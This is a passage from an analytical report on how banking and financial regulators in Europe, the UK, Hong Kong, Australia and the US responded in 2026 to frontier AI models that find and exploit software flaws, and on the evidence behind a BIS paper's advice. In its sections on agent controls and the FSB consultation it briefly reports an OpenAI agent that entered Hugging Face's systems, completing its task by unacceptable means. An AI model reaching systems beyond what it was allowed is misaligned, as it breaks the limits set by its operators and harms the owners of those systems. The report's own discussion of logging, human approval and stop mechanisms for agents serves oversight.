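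The UK had not ruled out new requirements either, although the May statement set no new expectations. In the July report, the Bank confirmed that it and the Prudential Regulation Authority would consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk, including risk from frontier AI. It was also considering adding AI scenarios to its existing security tests, in which several firms are disrupted at once and have less time to respond.

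### The European Central Bank's letter

On 7 July, the ECB wrote to the chief executives of all 110 banks it directly supervises, the largest in the euro area, according to The Star's *ECB presses banks on AI defence plans* (2026). Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, asked each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) described AI's effect on cyber threats as a long-term shift, not a temporary one or a danger from any single tool.

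The plan had to cover three short-term priorities: faster patching at scale, better monitoring and AI-enabled defence, and a check on whether the bank's supplier management was still adequate. Banks should protect internet-facing systems first, then cloud and internal systems. Longer-term work included replacing outdated technology and practising for fast attacks, zero-day vulnerabilities and the failure of a cloud service.

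Buch also told banks to promptly address weaknesses the ECB had already found, for example in its 2024 cyber resilience stress test. This may improve security more than any of the new planning, since attackers often use flaws that organisations have known about for years.

The ECB's letter was the most forceful of the responses because it combined a deadline with existing law. According to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, the ECB relied on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which already binds the banks. Each bank's supervisory team will discuss the plan with the bank and follow its progress, and the ECB will compare the plans and share its conclusions.

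But Buch set no deadline for installing patches, and offered the detailed measures in the annex "for consideration". The only deadline was for the plan, 116 days after the letter. An attacker might now exploit a flaw within hours or days, far sooner than that, though Buch also expected banks to take immediate measures rather than wait until October.

The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. Many of the same people answer supervisors' questions and fix the systems, so the delay gave them more time for patching.

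In the annex, Buch also invited banks to consider whether their wider risk policies, including those on granting loans, still reflected the changing threat. She did not explain the link to lending, but a cyber attack that stops a company from trading could also stop it from repaying its bank.

In *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, lawyers at A&O Shearman thought it reasonable to expect that BaFin and other national authorities would impose similar obligations on smaller European banks. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reported that the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities were already working with national supervisors on clearer expectations.

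### Hong Kong's preparation for a successful breach

The HKMA's circular of 2 June, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), is based on the assumption that more attacks will succeed. In it, Carmen Chu, the HKMA's head of banking supervision, asked banks to check whether their present controls would cope with faster and larger attacks. She also asked them to assess their suppliers, which attackers increasingly use as a way into banks, and to make sure that any supplier they need during a recovery has enough staff and equipment to help.

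Chu wrote that banks already had several layers of defence against zero-day vulnerabilities. Chu listed patching as one, though a true zero-day has no patch yet. Another was zero trust, in which systems keep checking users and devices instead of trusting everything inside the network.

The HKMA's response emphasized backups more than most of the other responses did. The HKMA already recommends that banks keep a secure tertiary data backup, an additional protected copy of their data for use after a destructive attack. It said banks that have one should see whether they can improve it, and banks that decided against one should reconsider.

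The HKMA is also developing a way to test whether banks can respond to and recover from an actual breach, and planned a first trial with selected banks for late 2026. Such a test could produce better evidence than a written plan, because a bank that has listed its backups may still be unable to restore its payment system from them.

The circular also launched a task force of authorities, financial firms and cyber experts. One of its aims is to reduce "information asymmetry", meaning that some organisations learn about new risks much sooner than others. Hong Kong faced this problem itself. On the day of the circular, Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview, and *When machines attack* lists 14 countries with new members, but Hong Kong is not among them.

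Existing law supports part of this work. Hong Kong has an ordinance on the computer systems of critical infrastructure, and a code of practice that took effect on 2 June explains how designated banks can meet their duties under it. The code was not a response to Mythos, but it means the HKMA does not have to rely on persuasion alone. In a separate circular on operational resilience, the HKMA (2026) asked for a clear, risk-based way to decide which weaknesses to fix first and by when. It too left the deadlines to the banks.

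Hong Kong's securities regulator sent a parallel circular on the same day to brokers, fund managers and virtual-asset platforms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission Urges Licensed Firms To Guard* (2026) reports that cyber incidents in the city had risen by a double-digit percentage in 2025. That was before Mythos Preview, which therefore cannot have caused the rise.

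### Australia and the risk of losing access

In late 2025 APRA, which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, had examined how 11 of these firms used AI. In its letter of 30 April, APRA (2026) reported that boards were enthusiastic about AI but relied too much on suppliers' presentations. Firms did not always patch fast enough for the new threat. Some depended on a single supplier for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would replace it.

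APRA asked firms to map their AI suppliers, including their suppliers' suppliers, and to have a workable fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. It threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that failed to control the risks, but said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage".

ASIC, which regulates markets and financial services, followed on 8 May with its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026). In it, Simone Constant, an ASIC commissioner, told firms not to "wait for perfect clarity" and listed a dozen steps, most of them ordinary security practices. She specifically asked firms to consider the problems that daily patching could create for testing and approving critical updates. She also reminded them of a court judgment that required FIIG Securities to pay A$2.5 million over cyber security failures,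 so Australia could already punish such failures without changing its rules.

Neither letter mentioned sovereign access risk. APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey raised it in a speech on 24 June, 12 days after the US export directive against Anthropic. She warned that "a regulatory decision made overseas" could disrupt any critical process or cyber defence that depended on one foreign model. She told boards to ask who controls access to a model, where it runs, what happens if it disappears and what the firm would use instead.

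The last question is especially important for defence. McCarthy Hockey also argued that firms would have to patch at machine speed and would need AI to do it. A bank that relied on a single American model for this could lose that ability overnight, while attackers kept their own AI tools. She urged firms to use the advanced models already available and get the basics right, and did not treat access to frontier models as a precondition.

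The warning has less formal weight than the letters because it was made in a speech. The regulators' August findings do not repeat it, although they include AI companies among the suppliers many firms depend on. But the warning follows from APRA's existing demand for a fallback, and a concrete case to plan for had arisen in June.

McCarthy Hockey expected firms with early access to share what they learned with other firms and suppliers. To help, APRA and ASIC held nine meetings in June and July with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that participants thought slow decisions could be as disruptive as technical weaknesses. If directors would be discussing a shutdown or the order of recovery for the first time during an attack, the firm should treat that as a priority gap.

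The meetings show what the industry thought but not how well it would cope. They also led larger firms to arrange workshops for smaller ones. Sharing information can raise competition problems, so the regulators advised firms to apply to the competition authority for an exemption if their cooperation might break the law. A formal application is poorly suited to sharing information that may be useful for only a few days.

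### Flexibility and detail in the United States

In a speech on 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called on supervisors to follow developments, coordinate across government, talk regularly to banks of all sizes, and review their own rules in light of industry feedback. On 4 June she told Congress that frontier models had dramatically accelerated the discovery of vulnerabilities, including in banking. *When machines attack* also cites her testimony for the view that banks should keep the flexibility to adopt AI in ways that suit their business and governance. This approach allows for differences between banks but gives a small bank's security team little practical guidance.

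New York's financial regulator gave far more detail. On 21 May it published two letters for firms covered by its cyber security regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) explains that firms should read them together. One is an advisory on frontier AI for chief information security officers. The other covers any period of unusually high cyber risk, whatever its cause. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* says this second letter sets out measures to reduce the number of places an attacker can reach, detect threats, and respond and recover.

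The AI advisory's main recommendations are that firms consider fixing vulnerabilities faster, working with suppliers to secure important dependencies, watching more closely for suspicious activity, and having a person check AI-written code before deploying it (Orrick, 2026).

The guidance is best practice, not law. The regulator noted that some measures exceed the minimum in its binding rules and that the right choice depends on each firm's systems, suppliers and threats, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026). The article also predicted that "heightened" risk would become normal as companies released more models. If so, measures recommended for exceptional periods would apply all the time, and an optional list could slowly become the standard for judging firms.

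### Warnings about the whole financial system

Most of these letters cover what individual firms should do. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, was more worried about many firms failing together. It adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July, the same day as the ECB's letter.

The accompanying ESRB report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), explains how faster exploitation could defeat established ways of managing vulnerabilities. Banks have relied on the delay between a patch's release and a working exploit, and the new models may remove most of that delay. The ESRB describes "unpatchable time windows", when attackers learn to exploit a flaw before a bank can test and install the patch.

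Patching faster creates another danger, because a bad update can stop a system without any attacker. The ESRB points to the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, which disrupted companies around the world and cost the Fortune 500 alone an estimated $5 billion or more. Suppose, with invented figures, that each round of patching has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage. The chance of at least one outage in a year would be:

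- with monthly patching: 1 − 0.995^12 ≈ 6%
- with weekly patching: 1 − 0.995^52 ≈ 23%
- with daily patching: 1 − 0.995^365 ≈ 84%

The real increase would probably be smaller, because frequent updates can each contain fewer changes. But a bank that patches much more often has to make each update safer or accept more outages.

When banks have many flaws to fix, they also start with the most serious. According to the ESRB, this works less well if too many flaws are critical, or if a model can combine several minor ones into a serious attack. If attackers used one flaw against many banks at once, the disruption could spread through payment and settlement systems, or through customers who lose confidence and move their money.

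The ESRB concludes that no fully effective framework exists for reducing this risk. It expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term, but defenders to benefit more in the long run. It also lists regulation among the things that slow defenders, because banks must test, document and approve changes. This assessment is less reassuring than the common message that existing rules are sound and firms only need to apply them faster.

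Parts of the report rest on thin evidence, as its repeated use of "reportedly" suggests. The ESRB acknowledges that there is little data on real use of the models, and it gives no probabilities for its three scenarios. In the mildest, criminals bankrupt several crypto firms and force the authorities to take over one bank. The report's description of who had access to the models was also out of date when it was published. It described Project Glasswing as effectively halted and access to Anthropic's latest models as revoked, but the US government had lifted the export controls a week earlier, and some early users had kept access to Mythos Preview throughout.

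The ESRB's larger point about dependence still holds despite that mistake. Nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and the ESRB fears that governments could use access to their models as leverage or permanently treat the models like military technology. It calls on the EU to increase its own capacity, expertise and "strategic autonomy", the term it used when publishing the warning. The report suggests the EU's AI Act as one possible tool, but the Act regulates models on the European market and cannot make a foreign government allow their export.

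The IMF argued that attackers may target regions with weaker defences, so countries with fewer resources could suffer disproportionately. McCarthy Hockey repeated this argument. IMF staff had also published a note, *Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in the financial sector*. *When machines attack* uses it to describe the move from AI that writes convincing phishing messages to AI that finds and exploits flaws by itself.

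The Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s June consultation is mainly about how financial firms can use AI safely. Under the proposals, firms' boards would limit what AI may do without human involvement and prohibit some uses. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, test them under controlled conditions, and have testers attack them before and after deployment. An AI agent would have its own identity on the network and only the permissions it needs. These controls would help if a bank's own agent behaved like the one that reached Hugging Face, but most would do little against a criminal using a model outside the bank.

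On 31 August the FSB's chair wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the cross-border threat, citing financial connections between countries and differences in their laws and cyber abilities. According to a Guardian report that Crisanto and colleagues cite, Anthropic was already planning in May to share with the FSB what Mythos had found about cyber flaws.

### Who should test the models before release

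Financial supervisors can tell banks to patch faster, but they have no power over what AI companies release. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called on 14 July for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before release and on recovering from attacks.

A US executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary national arrangement under which developers would let federal agencies examine certain advanced models before release. Officials had 60 days to develop the arrangement and a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised companies to allow for up to 30 days of government access. President Trump had planned to sign a similar order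 on 21 May but withdrew it over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The government issued its export directive against Anthropic ten days after the order. The review was voluntary, but the government had shown it could use compulsion afterwards, which gave developers a good reason to cooperate.

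The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which ones are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute patches. This could reduce duplicated work and spread the cost of securing shared software, but the overloaded maintainers would need more help, not just more reports. Banks are among the infrastructure operators that may get wider access to the government's security tools.

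The EU was further behind. In an action plan of 6 July, the European Commission promised to set up its own capacity for evaluating AI models, including their cyber abilities, in 2027. It also plans a secure platform for testing AI in cyber security with ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Until then, European authorities have to rely heavily on tests done by others. The ESRB's report, for example, used results from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute already examines models from several developers, so Bailey's proposal could build on its work. But under the British, American and European plans, developers would not have to delay a model that fails.

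### How far firms should use AI for defence

No authority required firms to defend themselves with AI, but some encouraged it more than others. McCarthy Hockey was the most enthusiastic, arguing that nothing would find and patch vulnerabilities faster. In May the ECB had also told banks to use the AI tools they already had. The British authorities only asked firms to consider AI-enabled defences, and ASIC recommended them "where appropriate". Baker McKenzie advised British firms to record their reasons for adopting or not adopting such tools.

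By July the ECB had attached more conditions. Buch wanted banks to assess the benefits and risks thoroughly before using AI to scan for flaws, and to keep people in charge of it. A scanner that can read a bank's code and change its systems would be valuable to an intruder, and an automatic repair can cause an outage as easily as one made by a person. But every check reduces the time the tools are supposed to save.

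The evidence that defensive AI tools work was mixed. McCarthy Hockey cited a World Economic Forum paper in which 77% of organisations used AI in cyber security and almost nine in ten reported greater efficiency, though greater efficiency does not necessarily mean fewer breaches. Participants in the Australian meetings reported that defensive AI they could properly control, measure and use at scale was still limited, and agreed that it could not replace basic security.

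Smaller firms would gain the most from automation but have the least money and expertise to introduce it. The ESRB notes that many of the costs, such as licences and specialist staff, are fixed, so they are a greater burden for a small bank than for a large one. It suggests extending existing industry schemes so that firms can share the use of frontier models.

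## 9 September 2026: the paper's argument and recommendations

*When machines attack* appeared on 9 September, after most of the official responses had been published. Crisanto and colleagues connected those responses with a causal argument that runs from what the new models can do to damage across the financial system. Their recommendations depend on this argument, so weak evidence for any step weakens the advice based on that step.

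### From faster exploits to shared damage

According to Crisanto and colleagues, frontier models find vulnerabilities and turn them into exploits faster than people can, and can combine several flaws into one attack. A bank still needs time to test, approve and install a patch, so attackers can exploit more flaws before the bank fixes them, which makes a breach more likely. Because banks share cloud, software and AI suppliers, a problem at one supplier can spread to many banks in several countries.

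This example uses invented figures to show how the window affects a bank. One bank installs patches every 30 days, while another installs each patch two days after its release. At the first bank, a patch released on a random day waits 15 days on average. The table shows the average number of days that attackers have an exploit before each bank installs the patch.

| When the exploit appears | Monthly patching | Two-day patching |
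|---|---|---|
| Ten days after the patch | 6.7 days (at most 20) | 0 days |
| On the same day as the patch | 15 days (at most 30) | 2 days |
| Seven days before the patch | 22 days (at most 37) | 9 days |

At the bank that patches monthly, two-thirds of patches wait more than ten days. Those delays leave the flaw exposed for ten days on average, so the average across all patches is about 6.7 days (2/3 × 10).

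If exploits appear at once instead of after ten days, the monthly bank's exposure more than doubles, even though the bank has changed nothing. Faster patching also becomes more valuable, saving 13 days of exposure per flaw instead of about seven. A zero-day vulnerability, shown in the last row, leaves even the fast bank exposed for nine days.

Exposure leads to a breach only if someone attacks. If there were a 1% chance each day that an attacker used the flaw against the bank, the chance of a breach would be about 14% over 15 days of exposure and about 2% over two days. Crisanto and colleagues do not estimate this daily chance. They acknowledge that an attacker needs more than an exploit, and a late patch does not make the other steps easier. Their prediction that the models make breaches more likely is therefore plausible, but they have not measured the increase.

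Other institutions share the concern about suppliers in the BIS paper. In the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry less about new kinds of attack than about how quickly, often and widely people could find and exploit flaws in technology that many firms share. In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the security firm Mandiant's investigations in 2025, Kutscher (2026) describes attackers who had already broken into providers of online software, stolen digital keys and used them to enter the systems of the providers' customers.

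The advice on speed can also increase sovereign access risk, if a bank comes to rely on one foreign model for its patching.

### Where "weeks to minutes" came from

The paper claims that the window between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation "has narrowed from weeks to minutes". The footnote to this claim cites the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, but only for the recommendation that banks patch outside their normal maintenance hours and accept more planned downtime.

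The next footnote, for a forecast by CrowdStrike, links to a page promoting a coalition through which the company and its partners offer help finding and fixing vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike's *Project QuiltWorks* has a nearly identical sentence about the window, with "collapsed" instead of "narrowed", and is probably where the claim came from.

CrowdStrike gives no measurement of the window on that page. It lists the rise in attacks by groups that use AI and in zero-day exploitation, along with the fastest breakout time of 2025, which was 27 seconds. Further down, it refers to exploits "measured in hours".

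CrowdStrike had been more careful elsewhere. Its post of 20 April 2026, *Frontier AI Is Collapsing the Exploit Window. Here’s How Defenders Must Respond*, said that the gap was approaching real time "in some cases". In its webinar advertisement, *Mythos Is a Wakeup Call*, "minutes" referred to the time a model needs to find a flaw, not the time between finding it and exploiting it.

Crisanto and colleagues are not consistent about the figure either. They write in their conclusion that the period "may be measured in hours", which is easier to defend.

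### What measurements show

No published measurement shows that the window in real attacks fell from weeks to minutes. Anthropic's fastest result, 31 minutes for a Windows flaw, came from a laboratory. Measurements of real attacks are in days and have different starting points.

Mandiant measures the average time from a patch's release to the flaw's exploitation. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attackers were, on average, exploiting flaws before a patch existed. The average had already fallen below zero before Mythos Preview, so frontier models cannot have been the main cause. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

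This average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and early use of zero-days can pull it down sharply. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, studied 495 vulnerabilities that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. By contrast, the median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

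That is a large fall, but other figures in the study do not show the same acceleration. The share of these flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43%. About 200 newly published flaws came under attack within 31 days, roughly the same as in Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025.

The full edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows that 304 of the 495 flaws (61%) had been public for more than 31 days before the first evidence of exploitation. If patches were available when the flaws became public, a bank that installed every patch within a month would have fixed most of them in time. However, the newest models were available for less than half of the six months covered, and mostly to defenders.

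Later data show stronger signs of acceleration. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The group counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, which is about two-thirds more per month.

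The increase came mainly from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, rather than from a large number of zero-days, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news story about the research. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch, which can reveal the flaw. Faster patching can prevent this kind of attack. The finding supports the paper's argument better than the sentence about minutes does, but the paper came out three weeks too early to use it.

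Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows a similar trend on another measure. The median time for a flaw to reach the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025. A bank supervisor could reasonably conclude that the window is shrinking and that some flaws have no window at all, but the evidence does not support treating a window of minutes as typical.

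### The six-month forecast

The linked page does not currently include CrowdStrike's forecast of more vulnerabilities in six months than in the last 30 years. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, made the forecast in May at an event for the company's sales partners in Miami Beach, according to CRN's *Patching Is ‘Just Phase One’ Of AI’s Disruption To Cybersecurity* (2026). He said recent announcements about AI models suggested it, but the article gives no calculation to support it.

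CrowdStrike's president, Mike Sentonas, had been calmer at the same event the day before. CRN's *CrowdStrike President* (2026) reported that he blamed misinformation for the fear that organisations had only hours to prepare. He expected that in 6 to 18 months people would be discovering 200 new vulnerabilities every day.

If he meant vulnerabilities in the public register, it was already adding more than 200 a day. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 6,824 published in May, or 220 a day. At 200 a day, six months would produce about 36,500, far fewer than the total for the last 30 years.

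Six months have now passed since Bernard's forecast. Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 68,570 vulnerabilities published from May to October 2026. The register held more than 300,000 at the end of 2025, according to Cynet's *How AI Is Changing CVE Management* (2026), so more than four times as many would have had to be published for the forecast to come true. The paper repeated the forecast in September without its original date, which makes the six months seem to start later. Even counting from that later start, the first three months produced only 49,146.

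Bernard, though, was talking about flaws discovered rather than published. By Garrity's count, only 126 of the more than 23,000 possible flaws that Anthropic reported had become published entries. The published total therefore can't show whether the forecast is right, but nobody has produced a count of discoveries that supports it.

Epoch AI counts 17,001 vulnerabilities published in October 2026, four times as many as in October 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), a German news article. The paper could have used the actual increase, rather than the forecast, to show how much work banks face.

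### What the paper recommends

Crisanto and colleagues present much of their advice as a description of what authorities already want. They give no numbered list of recommendations and rarely separate their own view from their survey of official responses. Still, the text and conclusion make their recommendations fairly clear.

The paper's first recommendations are for boards. It says directors should treat cyber risk as a strategic matter instead of leaving it to technical staff, and learn enough about AI to make informed decisions. They should also account for AI-enabled attacks when setting limits on risk, and make clear who decides what. The aim is to reduce the time between noticing a threat and acting on it. This makes sense, since a bank cannot patch in two days if it has to wait for a committee that meets once a month. But Crisanto and colleagues do not estimate how much delay comes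 from slow decisions and how much from old systems or a shortage of engineers.

According to the BIS paper, authorities increasingly consider periodic scans and fixed patching dates inadequate, and want banks to find and fix flaws faster and more continuously, with more help from AI. The paper also recommends that banks keep up older practices such as checking users' identities, writing secure software and reducing the number of places an attacker can reach.

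The paper does not propose its own deadline for patching, but it cites the British industry group CMORG, which expects patching within days and sometimes hours. According to Garrity, the US cyber security agency's directive BOD 26-04 recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. The criteria include whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much damage it could do and whether the affected system is exposed to the public. A bank could apply the same criteria without installing every patch that quickly.

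Since some attacks will succeed anyway, banks should also prepare to contain them, keep critical services running and restore the rest quickly. The measures include written response plans, more realistic exercises, and checks that important suppliers could still help during a crisis. A bank has to test its recovery plans because attackers may destroy its backups. Mandiant's investigations found that in 2025 ransomware groups targeted backup systems and deleted backups from cloud storage, according to Kutscher, who advises keeping backups separate from the company's main log-in system and in a form nobody can alter.

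Crisanto and colleagues say requirements should remain proportionate to a firm's size, complexity, business and risk, with a sound minimum for every firm and stronger requirements for those that rely more on frontier AI. Proportionality is sensible for governance and testing, where a small bank needs simpler arrangements than a large one. It is harder to apply to patching, because an exploit for a common remote-access device works just as well against a small bank.

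For shared suppliers, the paper recommends better maps of critical dependencies, tests with the suppliers, contracts that give banks access to information, and workable plans for continuing without a supplier. Banks should assess each supplier and also look for common points of failure. A bank can do this for its own services but usually cannot see how many other banks depend on the same supplier. Supervisors would have to combine the banks' information to find out.

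The last main recommendation is to share information faster among financial firms, supervisors, security agencies and technology companies, including across borders. A warning about a flaw is much less useful once attackers are using it. In the July BIS Bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues give more detail, suggesting common terms for describing threats, secure channels, legal protection for those who share, and arrangements under which participants both give and receive information. They also acknowledge that geopolitics may limit what countries tell each other about threats. The September paper says little about how to overcome this.

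### Extra controls for AI agents

Crisanto and colleagues make an exception to their general message for AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision. A bank that uses them should have:

- an inventory of its agents and a log of their activity
- limits on the tools, data and outside systems they can reach
- human approval for actions with serious consequences
- a reliable way to stop an agent or return its work to a person.

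The log should cover an agent's intermediate steps and the systems it used, as well as its final answer, because an agent can complete its task in an unacceptable way. The OpenAI agent that entered Hugging Face's systems did this. If an AI supplier reveals too little about its product, the bank should test the product more or restrict its use more tightly. The bank should also know how to provide the service manually if the agent stops working.

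These controls address a risk that already exists. VulnCheck found 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026. Intruders attacking one tool for building AI applications stole log-in details, probably including some for AI services. An agent with broad access to a bank's systems would give such an intruder much more to use.

Requiring human approval can also delay repairs. Installing a patch on a payment system can have serious consequences, so an AI tool that finds and fixes flaws in minutes might still have to wait hours for someone to approve the work. A bank could reduce the delay by approving certain kinds of repair in advance, but only if it trusts the tool to recognise which repairs still need approval.

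Crisanto and colleagues also warn that firms that have neglected basic security should not expect AI defences to make up for it. Rapid7's figures on how attackers got in support this: 43.9% of cases involved valid accounts without multi-factor authentication, a second check in addition to the password. An AI scanner may detect that the check is missing, but the bank still has to add it.

### How far authorities have converged

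One of the paper's two main claims is that financial authorities are converging on strengthening existing rules instead of writing separate ones for AI cyber threats. The survey behind this claim covers 11 jurisdictions, and Crisanto and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. Their table's heading refers to responses to Mythos Preview, so an authority that had not responded would not qualify. This makes the survey a poor guide to what supervisors in general are doing.

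The selection of jurisdictions is also narrow. Germany and Spain are counted separately from the European Union, although the ECB directly supervises their largest banks. South Africa is the only African jurisdiction, and Latin America, mainland China and India are missing. The authors thank the authorities they covered for comments on the paper. Those comments probably helped them get the facts right, but they do not replace an independent check on whether the responses agree.

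The paper defines a policy response broadly. For seven of the 11 jurisdictions, its table includes a letter, bulletin, formal request or similar document with instructions for firms. The entries for Germany, Singapore, Spain and the United States are based on less direct evidence, such as speeches and a task force. New York's much more detailed guidance appears only in a footnote.

Speeches are reasonable evidence of what supervisors currently think, but not of settled policy, because a later official can change the message without revising any document.

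Even the seven stronger cases show only limited agreement. The lack of binding rules is weak evidence that authorities did not plan to write any, because a new financial rule usually requires consultation and takes longer than the five months that had passed since the announcement of Mythos Preview. The Bank of England had already said it would consult on how firms manage cyber risk.

Convergence also means that authorities have moved closer together, and Crisanto and colleagues would need a comparison with an earlier period to show this. The authorities may agree now because most of them already followed the same international guidance. Crisanto and colleagues do describe the responses as still evolving and list only "selected" authorities, but their evidence then supports the narrower claim that several leading authorities chose similar first steps.

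### Whether the existing rules are enough

The paper's other main claim is that frontier AI requires faster execution of existing practices, not a fundamental change to the rules. The strength of this claim depends on what counts as fundamental. Crisanto and colleagues write that current standards cover "much of" the work of cyber resilience, but they also call for the additional controls on AI agents, more expertise among supervisors, and work to close "remaining gaps". They do not list those gaps, so readers cannot judge how large they are.

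The controls on AI agents would place a new requirement on banks, even if supervisors base them on an old duty to manage technology risk. A bank that has to log every intermediate step an agent takes has to build something it did not need before.

Other publications put more emphasis on change. Existing measures "must be expanded and sharpened", according to an IMF blog post republished by the business association EACCNY. Aldasoro and colleagues, also at the BIS, write that resilience frameworks must adapt in the medium term, for example with practical guidance on extreme AI-enabled attacks.

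The ESRB (2026) went furthest, judging that no fully effective framework exists. It added that a solution would need AI developers, software makers, security companies and open-source maintainers as well as banks and authorities. Financial supervisors have little or no power over many of these organisations, so applying even good banking rules more urgently cannot solve the whole problem.

Crisanto and colleagues would probably answer that they never claimed the framework was complete. They describe it as a "solid foundation" and support cooperation with suppliers and governments. Supervisors can also use old principles immediately, while a rule about a particular generation of AI models might be out of date before it took effect.

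This is a good reason to start with the existing rules, but a less convincing reason to stop there, because the rules are vague about what the paper wants to change. If a standard asks for timely patching without defining "timely", a supervisor can tell a bank to move faster, but the bank may reasonably ask how fast. The paper reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed several firms and found that the discovery of vulnerabilities was accelerating faster than they could respond, so more urgency alone may not be enough for those firms.

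### The cost of patching faster

Faster patching also has drawbacks that the paper hardly discusses. According to figures from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, Microsoft's monthly releases covered about 100 vulnerabilities on average before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

Attackers had exploited four of those 2,390 flaws, or about 0.17%, by the time of release. More may come under attack later, and nobody can reliably predict which ones. Still, a bank that rushed to install everything would spend most of its effort on flaws that attackers may never use. According to Garrity, the share of all published vulnerabilities with known exploitation fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The share was similar for flaws found with AI, where attackers had exploited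 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

In Fast Company Middle East, Sentonas argues that large organisations cannot test and install every fix without risking outages. His company sells help with choosing which flaws to fix first, but its own faulty update in July 2024 also gave it direct experience of the danger.

Financial Stability Board chair Andrew Bailey also connected the two problems in his August letter to the G20. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, he told firms and authorities to prepare for more vulnerabilities, faster patching and possibly new operational risks.

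*When machines attack* mentions greater tolerance for planned downtime in a footnote, and its annex lists tests of whether a bank can undo a change or switch to a backup system. Both measures are useful. A bank that can quickly remove a bad patch, for instance, can take the risk of installing patches sooner. But planned downtime is different from an unexpected failure of the payment system, and the paper does not compare the risk of such failures with the risk of delaying patches.

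A comparison would require estimates of what attacks and outages cost, but the paper contains none. Its two detailed cases, about Mexican government agencies and Hugging Face, do not help because neither concerns a financial firm. Yet finance accounted for 14.6% of the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025, second only to the technology sector.

In simple terms, rushing a patch is worthwhile if:

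fall in the chance of a breach × cost of a breach > rise in the chance of an outage × cost of an outage + cost of the extra work

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a breach would cost a bank $50 million and an outage $2 million. Rushing the patch raises the chance of an outage by 0.5 percentage points and requires $20,000 of extra work. The expected cost of rushing is $30,000, made up of $10,000 from the added outage risk and $20,000 for the work, so it pays off if it reduces the chance of a breach by more than 0.06 percentage points. A flaw that attackers are already using against other banks would easily meet that test, but most of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release probably would not.

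## September to December 2026: attacks and new supervision since the paper

Neither of the two detailed cases in *When machines attack* involved a financial firm. Three weeks after the paper came out, Shinhan Bank in South Korea confirmed a data breach, and investigators soon connected it with an attacker who had used AI against several Korean financial institutions. Supervisors in at least four countries also acted in these months. Most kept their existing rules, as Crisanto and colleagues had described, but South Korea has begun to replace one of its rules.

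### How New Zealand used the paper

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand cited the BIS paper in its half-yearly stability report on 17 November, according to News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026). The bank cited it for the claim that frontier models can find serious flaws and build working attacks on their own. The bank also shared the paper's concern about common suppliers, and added that smaller institutions may depend especially heavily on outside companies for technology and security expertise.

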